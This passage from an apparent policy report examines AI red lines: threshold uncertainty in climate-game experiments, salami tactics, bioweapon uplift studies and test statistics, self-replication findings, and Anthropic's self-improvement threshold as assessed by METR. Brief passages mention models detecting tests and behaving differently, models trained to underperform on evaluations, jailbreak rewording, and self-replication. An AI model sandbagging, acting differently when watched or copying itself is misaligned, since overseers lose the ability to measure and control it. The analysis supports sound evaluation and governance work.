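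The reason is how much one extra €1 chip is worth to its buyer. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, one more saves its buyer €15. If the required number could be anything from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range raises the chance of success by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, and so spends €1 to gain €0.20, while the group gains €2. The players are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they all bought the expensive chips, but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

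A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. An extra chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer when the range is ten chips wide, but only €0.80 when it is twenty wide. The theory predicts that cooperation becomes unstable at a width of 15.8 chips, and the students' behaviour did change sharply between ten and twenty.

When the threshold is known, by contrast, each player wants to contribute a fair share as long as the others do, so they only have to coordinate. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about where the danger began affected cooperation more than uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be.

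A companion paper, Barrett and Dannenberg's *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), is more directly about slow harms. It included a version with no threshold, in which every chip prevented a little damage. Groups bought 49 chips on average, although 100 would have been best for them collectively. They bought 77 when the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when they knew it was 150. Fear of a catastrophe at an unknown point produced more effort than gradual damage did, but not enough to prevent the catastrophe. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those in the other 2014 paper, so these are probably the same sessions and not a replication.

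Cooperation fell less sharply when players could see what others had done and respond. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 participants play a ten-round game in groups of six. Of the groups that knew they had to contribute $120, 90% contributed that much, compared with 30% of the groups that knew only that the required amount was between $0 and $240.

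Two more sets of groups started with the same wide range and received an early warning halfway through. When the warning narrowed the range to $108–132, 70% of groups reached $120, compared with 40% when it narrowed the range only to $84–156. With ten groups in each version, the difference between 70% and 30% was not statistically significant, but the narrow warning significantly raised contributions in the second half.

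Nobody knows exactly where AI becomes catastrophic, so governments are in the same position as the laboratory groups that mostly failed. Agreeing on a red line does not remove that uncertainty. If a company goes slightly past an agreed level of capability, probably nothing terrible will happen straight away. Governments would therefore have to impose a penalty that served the same purpose as the €15 loss in the laboratory. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about the climate, and point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Better testing of AI models might also help, but only if it greatly reduced the uncertainty.

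AI also differs from the game. The students' contributions added up, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one, whereas one reckless AI developer might be enough to cause a disaster however careful the others were. But few companies and countries can build the strongest models, so each can watch its main rivals and respond.

Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how this could help. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it falls with its rival's capability, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed of AI development. If the effective risk of disaster from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable. Between these thresholds, either outcome is possible, and the firms may race even though both would do better by holding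 back.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective risk of 0.9 falls between them. A leading firm that slows down temporarily against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than if it raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing. But if each expects the other to slow down too, restraint is stable.

A shared red line could create that expectation. But the model assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is, which was the easy case in the experiments. Restraint also becomes harder if firms can hide their internal AI models, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices.

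Researchers disagree about which game-theory model fits the competition between AI developers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* calls it a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but fears being the only one to hold back. Roussel and colleagues find that either is possible, depending largely on how bad states think a loss of control would be. Rivals are especially likely to race when they are nearly level. In some other cases, the leader would pause while the laggard kept going. Two of these researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but they do not assume in their model that a ban would work.

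A red line would help most in a trust dilemma, where each side mainly needs assurance that the other will stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would prefer to break the agreement even if it were certain its rival would keep it.

### Commitment and salami tactics

A government that weighs each case can make an exception whenever the benefits look large enough, and lobbyists and generals will keep bringing it such cases. If it has drawn a fixed line, people are more likely to notice when it gives way. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book on military strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling explains that the whole purpose of a commitment is to be hard to get out of at short notice. If a government could cancel a commitment just by saying so, nobody would rely on it. Breaking one also makes the government's other commitments less believable.

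In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the two restrictions the company refused to drop were specific, so outsiders could tell whether it had given way. If it had promised only to use good judgement about military work, it could have conceded both points without obviously breaking its word. Specific restrictions are also rigid, which is a disadvantage if they turn out to be drawn in the wrong place.

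Schelling also explains why it is easier to forbid something before anyone does it. "Stop where you are" is a simple demand, but "go back" needs a distance and a deadline. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons only requires governments to refrain. A limit on how strongly a social media feed may hold people's attention requires companies to change a product people already use every day, and a regulator would have to specify how much and by when.

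Even a clear commitment can wear away without anyone openly breaking it. Schelling imagines parents who tell a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then starts to wade. Soon the parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. They never objected along the way because each step was so small.

Schelling calls this "salami tactics". *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of getting his opponents to cut off parts of their own party like slices of salami. The article uses a formal model to work out when a state will find such tactics attractive:

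- Its rival would find it costly to retaliate.
- The rival is unlikely to be able to reverse the step.
- The step itself is cheap.
- The rival does not much fear further steps.
- The state expects that further gains will be possible.

An AI product can meet all five conditions. Suppose the law forbids hospitals from using software to diagnose patients without a doctor. A hospital first uses the software for second opinions. A year later the software drafts each diagnosis and a doctor edits it. Then the hospital cuts its staff and gives each remaining doctor 200 drafts a day to sign. A doctor still approves every diagnosis, so the hospital can say it has never broken the law, but the doctors may no longer be checking anything. By then a regulator cannot easily restore the old arrangement, because the hospital no longer has enough doctors.

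Salami tactics sometimes fail. The Soviet Union had long been building up its position in Cuba when the United States responded forcefully in 1962. Schelling suggests that a country can discourage small violations by occasionally reacting to one unpredictably. A regulator could hardly do the same, because companies are entitled to know in advance what the law forbids, and that predictability was one of the main reasons for having a rule.

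This erosion can also happen with extreme risks, because a developer can approach a dangerous capability in small steps. But an attack with an engineered virus would be an unmistakable event, while over-reliance and democratic erosion may never produce one. There may not even be a rival to deter, because the hospital's managers want shorter queues and the doctors trust software that is usually right.

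A legislature could invent a threshold, for example by requiring doctors to spend at least five minutes on each diagnosis. But it would then have to explain to a hospital with a long waiting list why four minutes was unacceptable.

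## How can a red line be turned into something measurable?

Suppose a law says that no AI system may help anyone make a biological weapon. Few people would object, but an official deciding whether to approve a new model could not apply the law as written, because a biology textbook also helps, in a sense. Someone has to decide how much help is too much, how to measure it, and what a company must do if its model reaches that limit.

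Getting from the prohibition to a test takes six steps:

| Step | In the case of biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Outcome feared | An attack that kills many people |
| Route to it | Someone who lacks the necessary expertise gets it from an AI model |
| Capability required | The model helps that person much more than other sources would |
| Observable indicator | How much better people do at relevant tasks with the model than without it |
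| Threshold | An improvement large enough to worry about, but still short of an intolerable one |
| Action | The company stops, or adds safeguards and tests again |

At each step, something easier to observe replaces something people care about more. A company can therefore pass the final test even if the danger has grown.

### From the disaster to the capability

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Companies write their biological thresholds for far larger attacks, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Anthropic's upper threshold refers to damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model could therefore pass a test designed around a pandemic and still help someone kill 60 people, a risk that California's law covers.

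A model might help a novice copy a known weapon, or help a well-funded team of experts develop a new one. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate thresholds for roughly these two cases. Each case needs its own test, because advice that greatly helps a student may be obvious to a virologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

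An attacker also has to succeed at several stages, some of which mostly take information, while others take materials and practical skill. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If someone has a 50% chance of getting the planning right and a 1% chance of managing the practical work, their overall chance is 0.5%. A model that made the planning perfect would raise it only to 1%. Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on this protection for long, because laboratory automation and specialised biological software are making the practical work easier. An attacker may also have more than one way to complete a difficult stage.

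Companies usually describe the capability itself in words such as "significantly help", which can cover more than the company intended. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that, if its upper threshold was read literally, "many models already" gave significant help to people working on new weapons. Anthropic said that this reading missed the risk it was worried about, and that it would probably revise the wording. When it assessed a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, it described the same threshold as "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which sounds considerably harder to reach. The new wording may describe the danger better, but an inspector who had enforced the earlier wording literally would have had to act against models that Anthropic considered well short of the line.

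### What uplift studies have found

An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people by comparing those who are given the model with those who are given only the internet. Such studies were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with running one, and that study had just eight to ten people in each group.

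*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on stand-in tasks that together resembled the production of a virus. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the models' safety filters were off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

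The AI group did tend to get further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might not have helped at all or might have more than doubled the success rate. Both groups said YouTube helped them most.

AI made far more difference to work at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on screen, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which expert scores existed. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks. A regulator who looked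 only at the written answers would think novices had caught up with experts, even though most of them would fail in a laboratory.

Even within one study, the conclusion can depend on which indicator is used. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 participants, who wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI.

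The researchers decided in advance that the model would cross the line if it improved any score by at least 10% of the scale and the improvement was statistically significant. This had to hold both for people who planned with AI from the start and for people who used it to revise an existing plan. The model crossed the line only for radiological plans. The researchers also measured how often the model's instructions reached expert level, with a cut-off of 10%. The model exceeded that limit in all four fields, reaching 19% in biology. It often gave expert-quality instructions, but they did not make people's plans much better than an internet search would have.

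Researchers must also decide what "without the model" means. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam helped a novice more than Kimi K3, an AI model that was already available. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection treated it as only one piece of evidence.

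In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, warn that relying on comparisons of this kind is a slippery slope. If each of five successive models raises a novice's score by 10 points over the last, the fifth is 50 points better than no AI at all, though none looked much more dangerous than its predecessor. A baseline with a fixed date avoids this problem, but it will become harder to maintain as fewer people do this sort of work without AI.

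### How far from the danger should the threshold be?

Raman and colleagues recommend treating a model as an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

- It raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another important quality of the attacker's plans by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
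- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

For example, if novices score 20 on a test and experts score 80, the third threshold is 50. If novices already score 70, halfway is 75, but a model that raised their score to 75 would not cross this threshold because the gain is only 5 points.

None of these results would mean that an attack was likely. The group set its thresholds at a "substantial" increase in danger, short of a "severe" one, which it equates with raising a non-expert to expert level. It did so partly because risk estimates are uncertain and tests may miss some of what a model can do. Safeguards are also unreliable, since users find ways around them or remove them with further training. The group wants a larger margin for models whose weights, the numbers that make them work, have been published, because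 the company cannot take those models back when somebody discovers a new way to misuse them.

The Berkeley group also did not want to set the thresholds as low as possible, because companies would have a reason to run insensitive tests if any detectable improvement counted as intolerable. The group gives a 10% gain on a single measure as an example of an effect that is detectable but less than significant. Amazon's researchers used an improvement of that size as their limit, so a model that reliably improved plans by 15 points could cross Amazon's line and stay within the Berkeley group's.

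The numbers are provisional, and the group says it is aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds. It took 25 points as roughly equivalent to a warning level that Anthropic had used, and did not derive the figure from an estimate of how many attacks would follow.

A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. The Berkeley group describes two options. A company can compare the threshold with its best estimate of the uplift (the lenient rule) or with the upper end of the plausible range (the strict rule). In the laboratory trial, the published counts for the core tasks as a whole imply that AI changed the completion rate by between about −9 and +6 points, so the models pass under both rules. But on one task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The best estimate for that task is 14 points, and the upper end of the 95% range is about 29. If a regulator counted it as a relevant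 stage, the models would pass under the lenient rule but not the strict one.

The strict rule is better for extreme risks. Under the lenient rule, a company could test ten people, get an inconclusive result and report that it had found no worrying effect. Under the strict rule, an inconclusive result means the company must test more people, as the Berkeley group recommends when the range overlaps the threshold. The extra testing takes time and money, but a company could avoid it by not releasing the model.

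### Early-warning lines and what they trigger

A company that discovers a problem only at the red line may have no time to respond. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a "yellow line" below each red line that IDAIS published. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing. Models above it would need stricter testing and stronger safety measures, but their developers could carry on.

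The yellow line has to be far enough below the red line to give warning before a model crosses the red one. Suppose each new model adds about 10 points to a test score, and the test can be wrong by 8. If the gap were only 5 points, one model could appear to be below the yellow line and the next could be past the red one. The gap would have to be at least 18 points, to cover both the 10-point gain and the 8-point error.

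Anthropic's trials show how hard such a signal can be to interpret. The company had decided in advance to treat a doubling of participants' scores as a warning sign. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97. The company then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful. Because the trials had small samples and no published margins of error, outsiders cannot tell whether the models were approaching the line, had stopped short of it or had already crossed it.

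Crossing a line should lead to a specific action. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons, though it had not established that the model did so. This is the cautious way to use a threshold, since the company has to act while the risk is still uncertain.

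Anthropic has been less strict about its upper threshold, which covers help with new weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the assessment depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Relying on such evaluations is a practical problem for an early-warning system. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models.

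Amazon responded to its radiological result by retraining the model and updating its content filter. When it reran the test, the model no longer crossed the line. That result is enough for a capability threshold, but under a strict red line Amazon would also have to show that the model had lost the ability rather than just learned to withhold it.

### How much risk justifies a threshold?

A regulator could choose 25 points, 15 or 40. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose justifying the choice with a risk threshold. A government or company would first set the maximum risk it will accept, then model how AI could lead to the harm, and put the capability threshold where the risk would exceed that maximum.

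The yearly risk from misuse is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm from a success. Suppose a government decides that an AI model may add no more than 10 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. Suppose also that experts estimate that two groups a year will attempt an attack, and that a successful one would kill 1,000 people. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most half a percentage point, because 2 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 10.

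The model that made an attacker's planning perfect raised the chance of success from 0.5% to 1%, which would use up the whole allowance. The government would have to set its threshold at or below that level of planning help. If experts expected 20 attempts a year instead of two, the same model would add 100 deaths, and the threshold would have to be much stricter.

This method forces people to say what they will accept before they see how a profitable new model performs. Other industries use it too, but they usually compare the estimated risk directly with the limit. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues do not think estimates of AI risk are reliable enough for that. They recommend that companies base decisions mainly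 on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them.

Biology is an especially difficult case. Researchers who study hacking can count real attacks and correct their estimates, but there have been hardly any sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Experts therefore have to guess all three numbers in the calculation and can't check their guesses against past attacks. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common threshold for the main AI companies and concluded that the evidence was too limited. The calculation is still useful for showing which guesses matter. In the example, a disagreement over the number of attempts changed the answer tenfold, and testing the AI model would not settle that disagreement.

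### How many clean tests are enough?

Uplift studies measure what a model can do. For a behaviour red line, such as a rule that a model must never give certain weapons advice, testers instead need to measure how often the model breaks the rule. A well-built model will rarely do so, so testers may see no failures and then have to work out how much that proves.

If trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any failure rate that would make such a result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers who see no failures in 100 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. With 1,000 trials, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

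To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same limit. A model that only just meets this limit would still fail 100 times a day if people used it a million times a day. To reduce that to one failure a day, the limit would have to be one in a million, which would take about three million trials without a failure to show.

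Proving through flight alone that an aircraft meets the standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take some three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single plane. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the ways known parts can fail. Jackson and colleagues explain that this approach suits language models poorly, because nobody can list in advance all the ways the models might fail, and their reasoning is hard to inspect.

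The 3/n calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If testers try only requests for weapons advice, the result applies only to such requests. If 1,000 of the day's million requests are of that kind, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows one failure every ten days rather than 100 a day. Testers therefore need to state which requests they are counting.

A more serious problem is that attackers do not send random requests. They reword a question until something works, then share that wording. A model could pass 30,000 ordinary tests and still fail every time someone uses one particular phrase. Asking 30 questions 1,000 times each also does not amount to 30,000 independent trials. For a red line against misuse, the calculation is best read as the minimum testing a company should do, and it provides very little evidence of how the model would hold up against a determined attacker.

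### Has AI already crossed the line on self-replication?

Self-replication should be one of the easier red lines to test, since a system either copies itself or does not. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (cited in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, 2025). They counted a model as having replicated if it produced a live, separate copy of itself.

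The UK's AI Security Institute uses its RepliBench tests to measure separately the abilities a model would need to replicate on its own in the outside world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows the institute's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on other tasks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise describes models as having many of the components of autonomous replication. On loss of control more generally, the international report concluded in February 2026 that current systems could not yet reliably combine the necessary abilities over long periods in real environments.

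Both sets of findings can be right. A model may be able to copy itself onto a machine where nothing blocks it, but be unable to keep copies running while people try to shut them down. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats the environment and the model's capability as separate parts of the risk, so the same model can pass in a secure environment and fail in an open one.

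On a literal reading, the Fudan researchers have a good case. The IDAIS red line forbids any system that can copy itself without human approval and help, whether or not the copy survives. But computer worms have copied themselves for decades, and nobody thinks that every worm threatens human control of AI. Replication is dangerous because the copies could persist and act against people's wishes, and the British tests come closer to measuring that.

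The early result still matters because the Berkeley group recommends setting the threshold for self-replication several levels before the red line. Under this approach, a working copy made in a laboratory would be a reason for stricter controls long before a model could survive outside the laboratory. The dispute would then be about whether the models had crossed only the early threshold or also the red line.

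Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are several generations old, so their shortcomings in both results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of December 2026 can do.

### The limits of testing

When a company's release date depends on a test for dangerous capabilities, the company has a reason to want a low score. It could recruit participants who are bad at using AI, give them too little time, or train its model to do badly on questions resembling the test.

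An uplift study can understate the danger even when no one cheats. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, AI models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. The novices were evidently not getting all the help the models could give, and more practised users might get more. The result of an uplift study therefore depends on the participants' skill as well as the model's ability, and it can go out of date as people learn, even if the model doesn't change.

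A test also stops showing which models are more dangerous once nearly every new model gets close to full marks. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that combined room for higher scores, wide acceptance and coverage of the whole route to an attack. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

Making a test more precise can take it further from the original concern. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said of self-improvement that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared risk. The same is true of biological weapons. A score on a set of virology questions is easy to reproduce, but the concern is how many people could carry out an attack, which no one can measure directly.

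In *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, Lee (2026) proposes measuring the patterns in a model's reasoning instead of testing forbidden cases one by one. Lee argues that no list of forbidden answers can be complete, and that a model's priorities affect its answers even to questions nobody has thought of. Lee had seven models make about 397,000 choices in total between pairs of values, types of evidence and sources of information, then ranked each model's preferences and defined 27 warning signs.

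One warning sign is that a model ranks power among its top five values out of ten. All seven models ranked it ninth or tenth. Another is that a model chooses security over the alternative at least 95% of the time. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did so 96.6% of the time.

This takes few resources to measure and is easy to repeat, and it might help regulators decide where to look more closely. It is not yet a basis for a red line. Lee acknowledges that the link between these rankings and what a model does in ordinary use still has to be validated. The limits come from the same seven models, so a model counts as abnormal largely because it differs from the others, and a fault they all shared could go unnoticed. For biological weapons, the method would miss the main danger, because a model with unobjectionable priorities can still be able to help an attacker who hides what the information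 is for.

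## What happened when AI companies neared a line on self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. If each generation of models helped build the next one faster, developers would have less and less time to check that a new model was safe. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold it had set for this danger, so its response is a good test of whether a measured limit changes what a company does. It had promised stronger safeguards at that point, not a halt, and it announced no pause.

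### Automation by degrees

Every leading developer would already violate a ban on using AI for AI research. AI writes code, runs experiments and analyses results, and its share of the work grows gradually. Anthropic tracks this share on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely on its own). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction, with human oversight. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's measured AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any area.

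Regulators can't tell from these percentages where to draw a line. A limit of 50% would be arbitrary, and one of 100% might come too late, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still did a few essential jobs.

It is also hard to tell how much AI speeds up research. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Suppose coding used to take 60% of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times as fast. The same work would then take 47.5% as long, and the researcher would be about twice as productive.

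Kwa estimates that coding tools alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree. Even if the researchers' output did double, the pace of progress might not, because experiments also require computing power.

### What AI researchers think of a red line

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about automated AI research and whether governments should set red lines for it. They had invited 182 people, found through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Of the 25 who agreed, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in academia, and five were at other companies or non-profits. The interviews took place in August and September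 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

Twenty of the 25 participants in this study named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split over red lines. Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. A forecasting researcher complained that making a line more concrete moves it further from the feared risk.

Later evidence from Anthropic supports the complaint. One participant had suggested watching for AI that made researchers ten times as productive. In informal polls and interviews in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic employees using the company's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Anthropic would therefore have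 passed a tenfold limit on self-reported productivity while remaining far below a tenfold limit on the pace of progress.

Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce a line. One researcher at a leading company said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to prove they were following the rules, and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company had automated its research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often saying so without being asked.

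The reasons they gave are more informative than the numbers. The sample was small and not random, a single researcher developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and an AI model helped sort participants into camps. Employees of AI companies also have an interest in avoiding hard limits, although several of the objections would hold no matter who raised them.

### Anthropic's threshold

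In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from 8 July, there are two ways to cross the line on automated AI research:

- Substitution: Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.
- Acceleration: the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

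Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. Anthropic's example is a company whose "effective scaleup", which combines more computing power with more efficient algorithms, is normally ninefold in a year. At double the rate, it would be 81-fold (nine times nine). The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

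The last condition excludes a case that might look like a crossing. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it back to normal. Research would be twice as fast as without AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because progress might only continue at its usual speed. The company clarified this in July, three months after an earlier revision of the wording, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

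Anthropic's planned response has five main parts:

- complete ambitious security projects against the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or models
- assess its models systematically for undesirable behaviour and tendencies
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
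- publish risk reports on this work, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert

The list does not include a pause. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it promises to delay development until it loses its significant lead or can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs. In other situations, including a close race against less careful rivals, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

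### What METR found

METR staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and the use of AI agents, and internal surveys. They also held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff.

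In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved conclude that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

| Estimate | Speed compared with before | Range |
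|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3–3 |
| Growth in index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 |
| The same growth under other analysis choices | | 1.1–2.9 |
| Growth when all developers' models are included | 1.4 times | |

If Anthropic's threshold is exactly 2, these figures cannot show whether the company crossed it. The index's best estimate is just below 2, but the upper end of its range is well above it. A regulator would need to have chosen between the lenient and strict rules for uncertain results before seeing the figures, because afterwards each side would argue for the rule that suited it.

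The lower figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look larger than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR also warns that the index favours tasks with checkable answers and has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic's models would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Even if the 80% figure is well off, AI would still be a substantial cause.

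AI mostly assisted people rather than working alone, so the companies probably did not cross the IDAIS red line, which forbids self-improvement without human approval and help, even though the pace may have doubled. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had revised its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received new information.

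Anyone relying only on released products would have missed much of this. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's data included three internal models stronger than any the public had seen. Of the 20 participants in Field and colleagues' study who gave a clear answer, half had expected companies to keep models that could speed up AI research to themselves, and only a fifth had expected a public release.

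### Evidence that the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since a report meant to warn about acceleration should not cause more of it. But it does not explain why a government inspector could not see the evidence in confidence.

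The dispute over Anthropic's risk reports shows why outside access matters. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but estimated that it was less than twofold.

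*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less reassuring private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

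Anthropic's public wording was accurate but suggested a comfortable margin that did not exist. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

### From "imminently" to "met"

Anthropic changed its position within days. On 2 November it amended its share prospectus to say that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for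 future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

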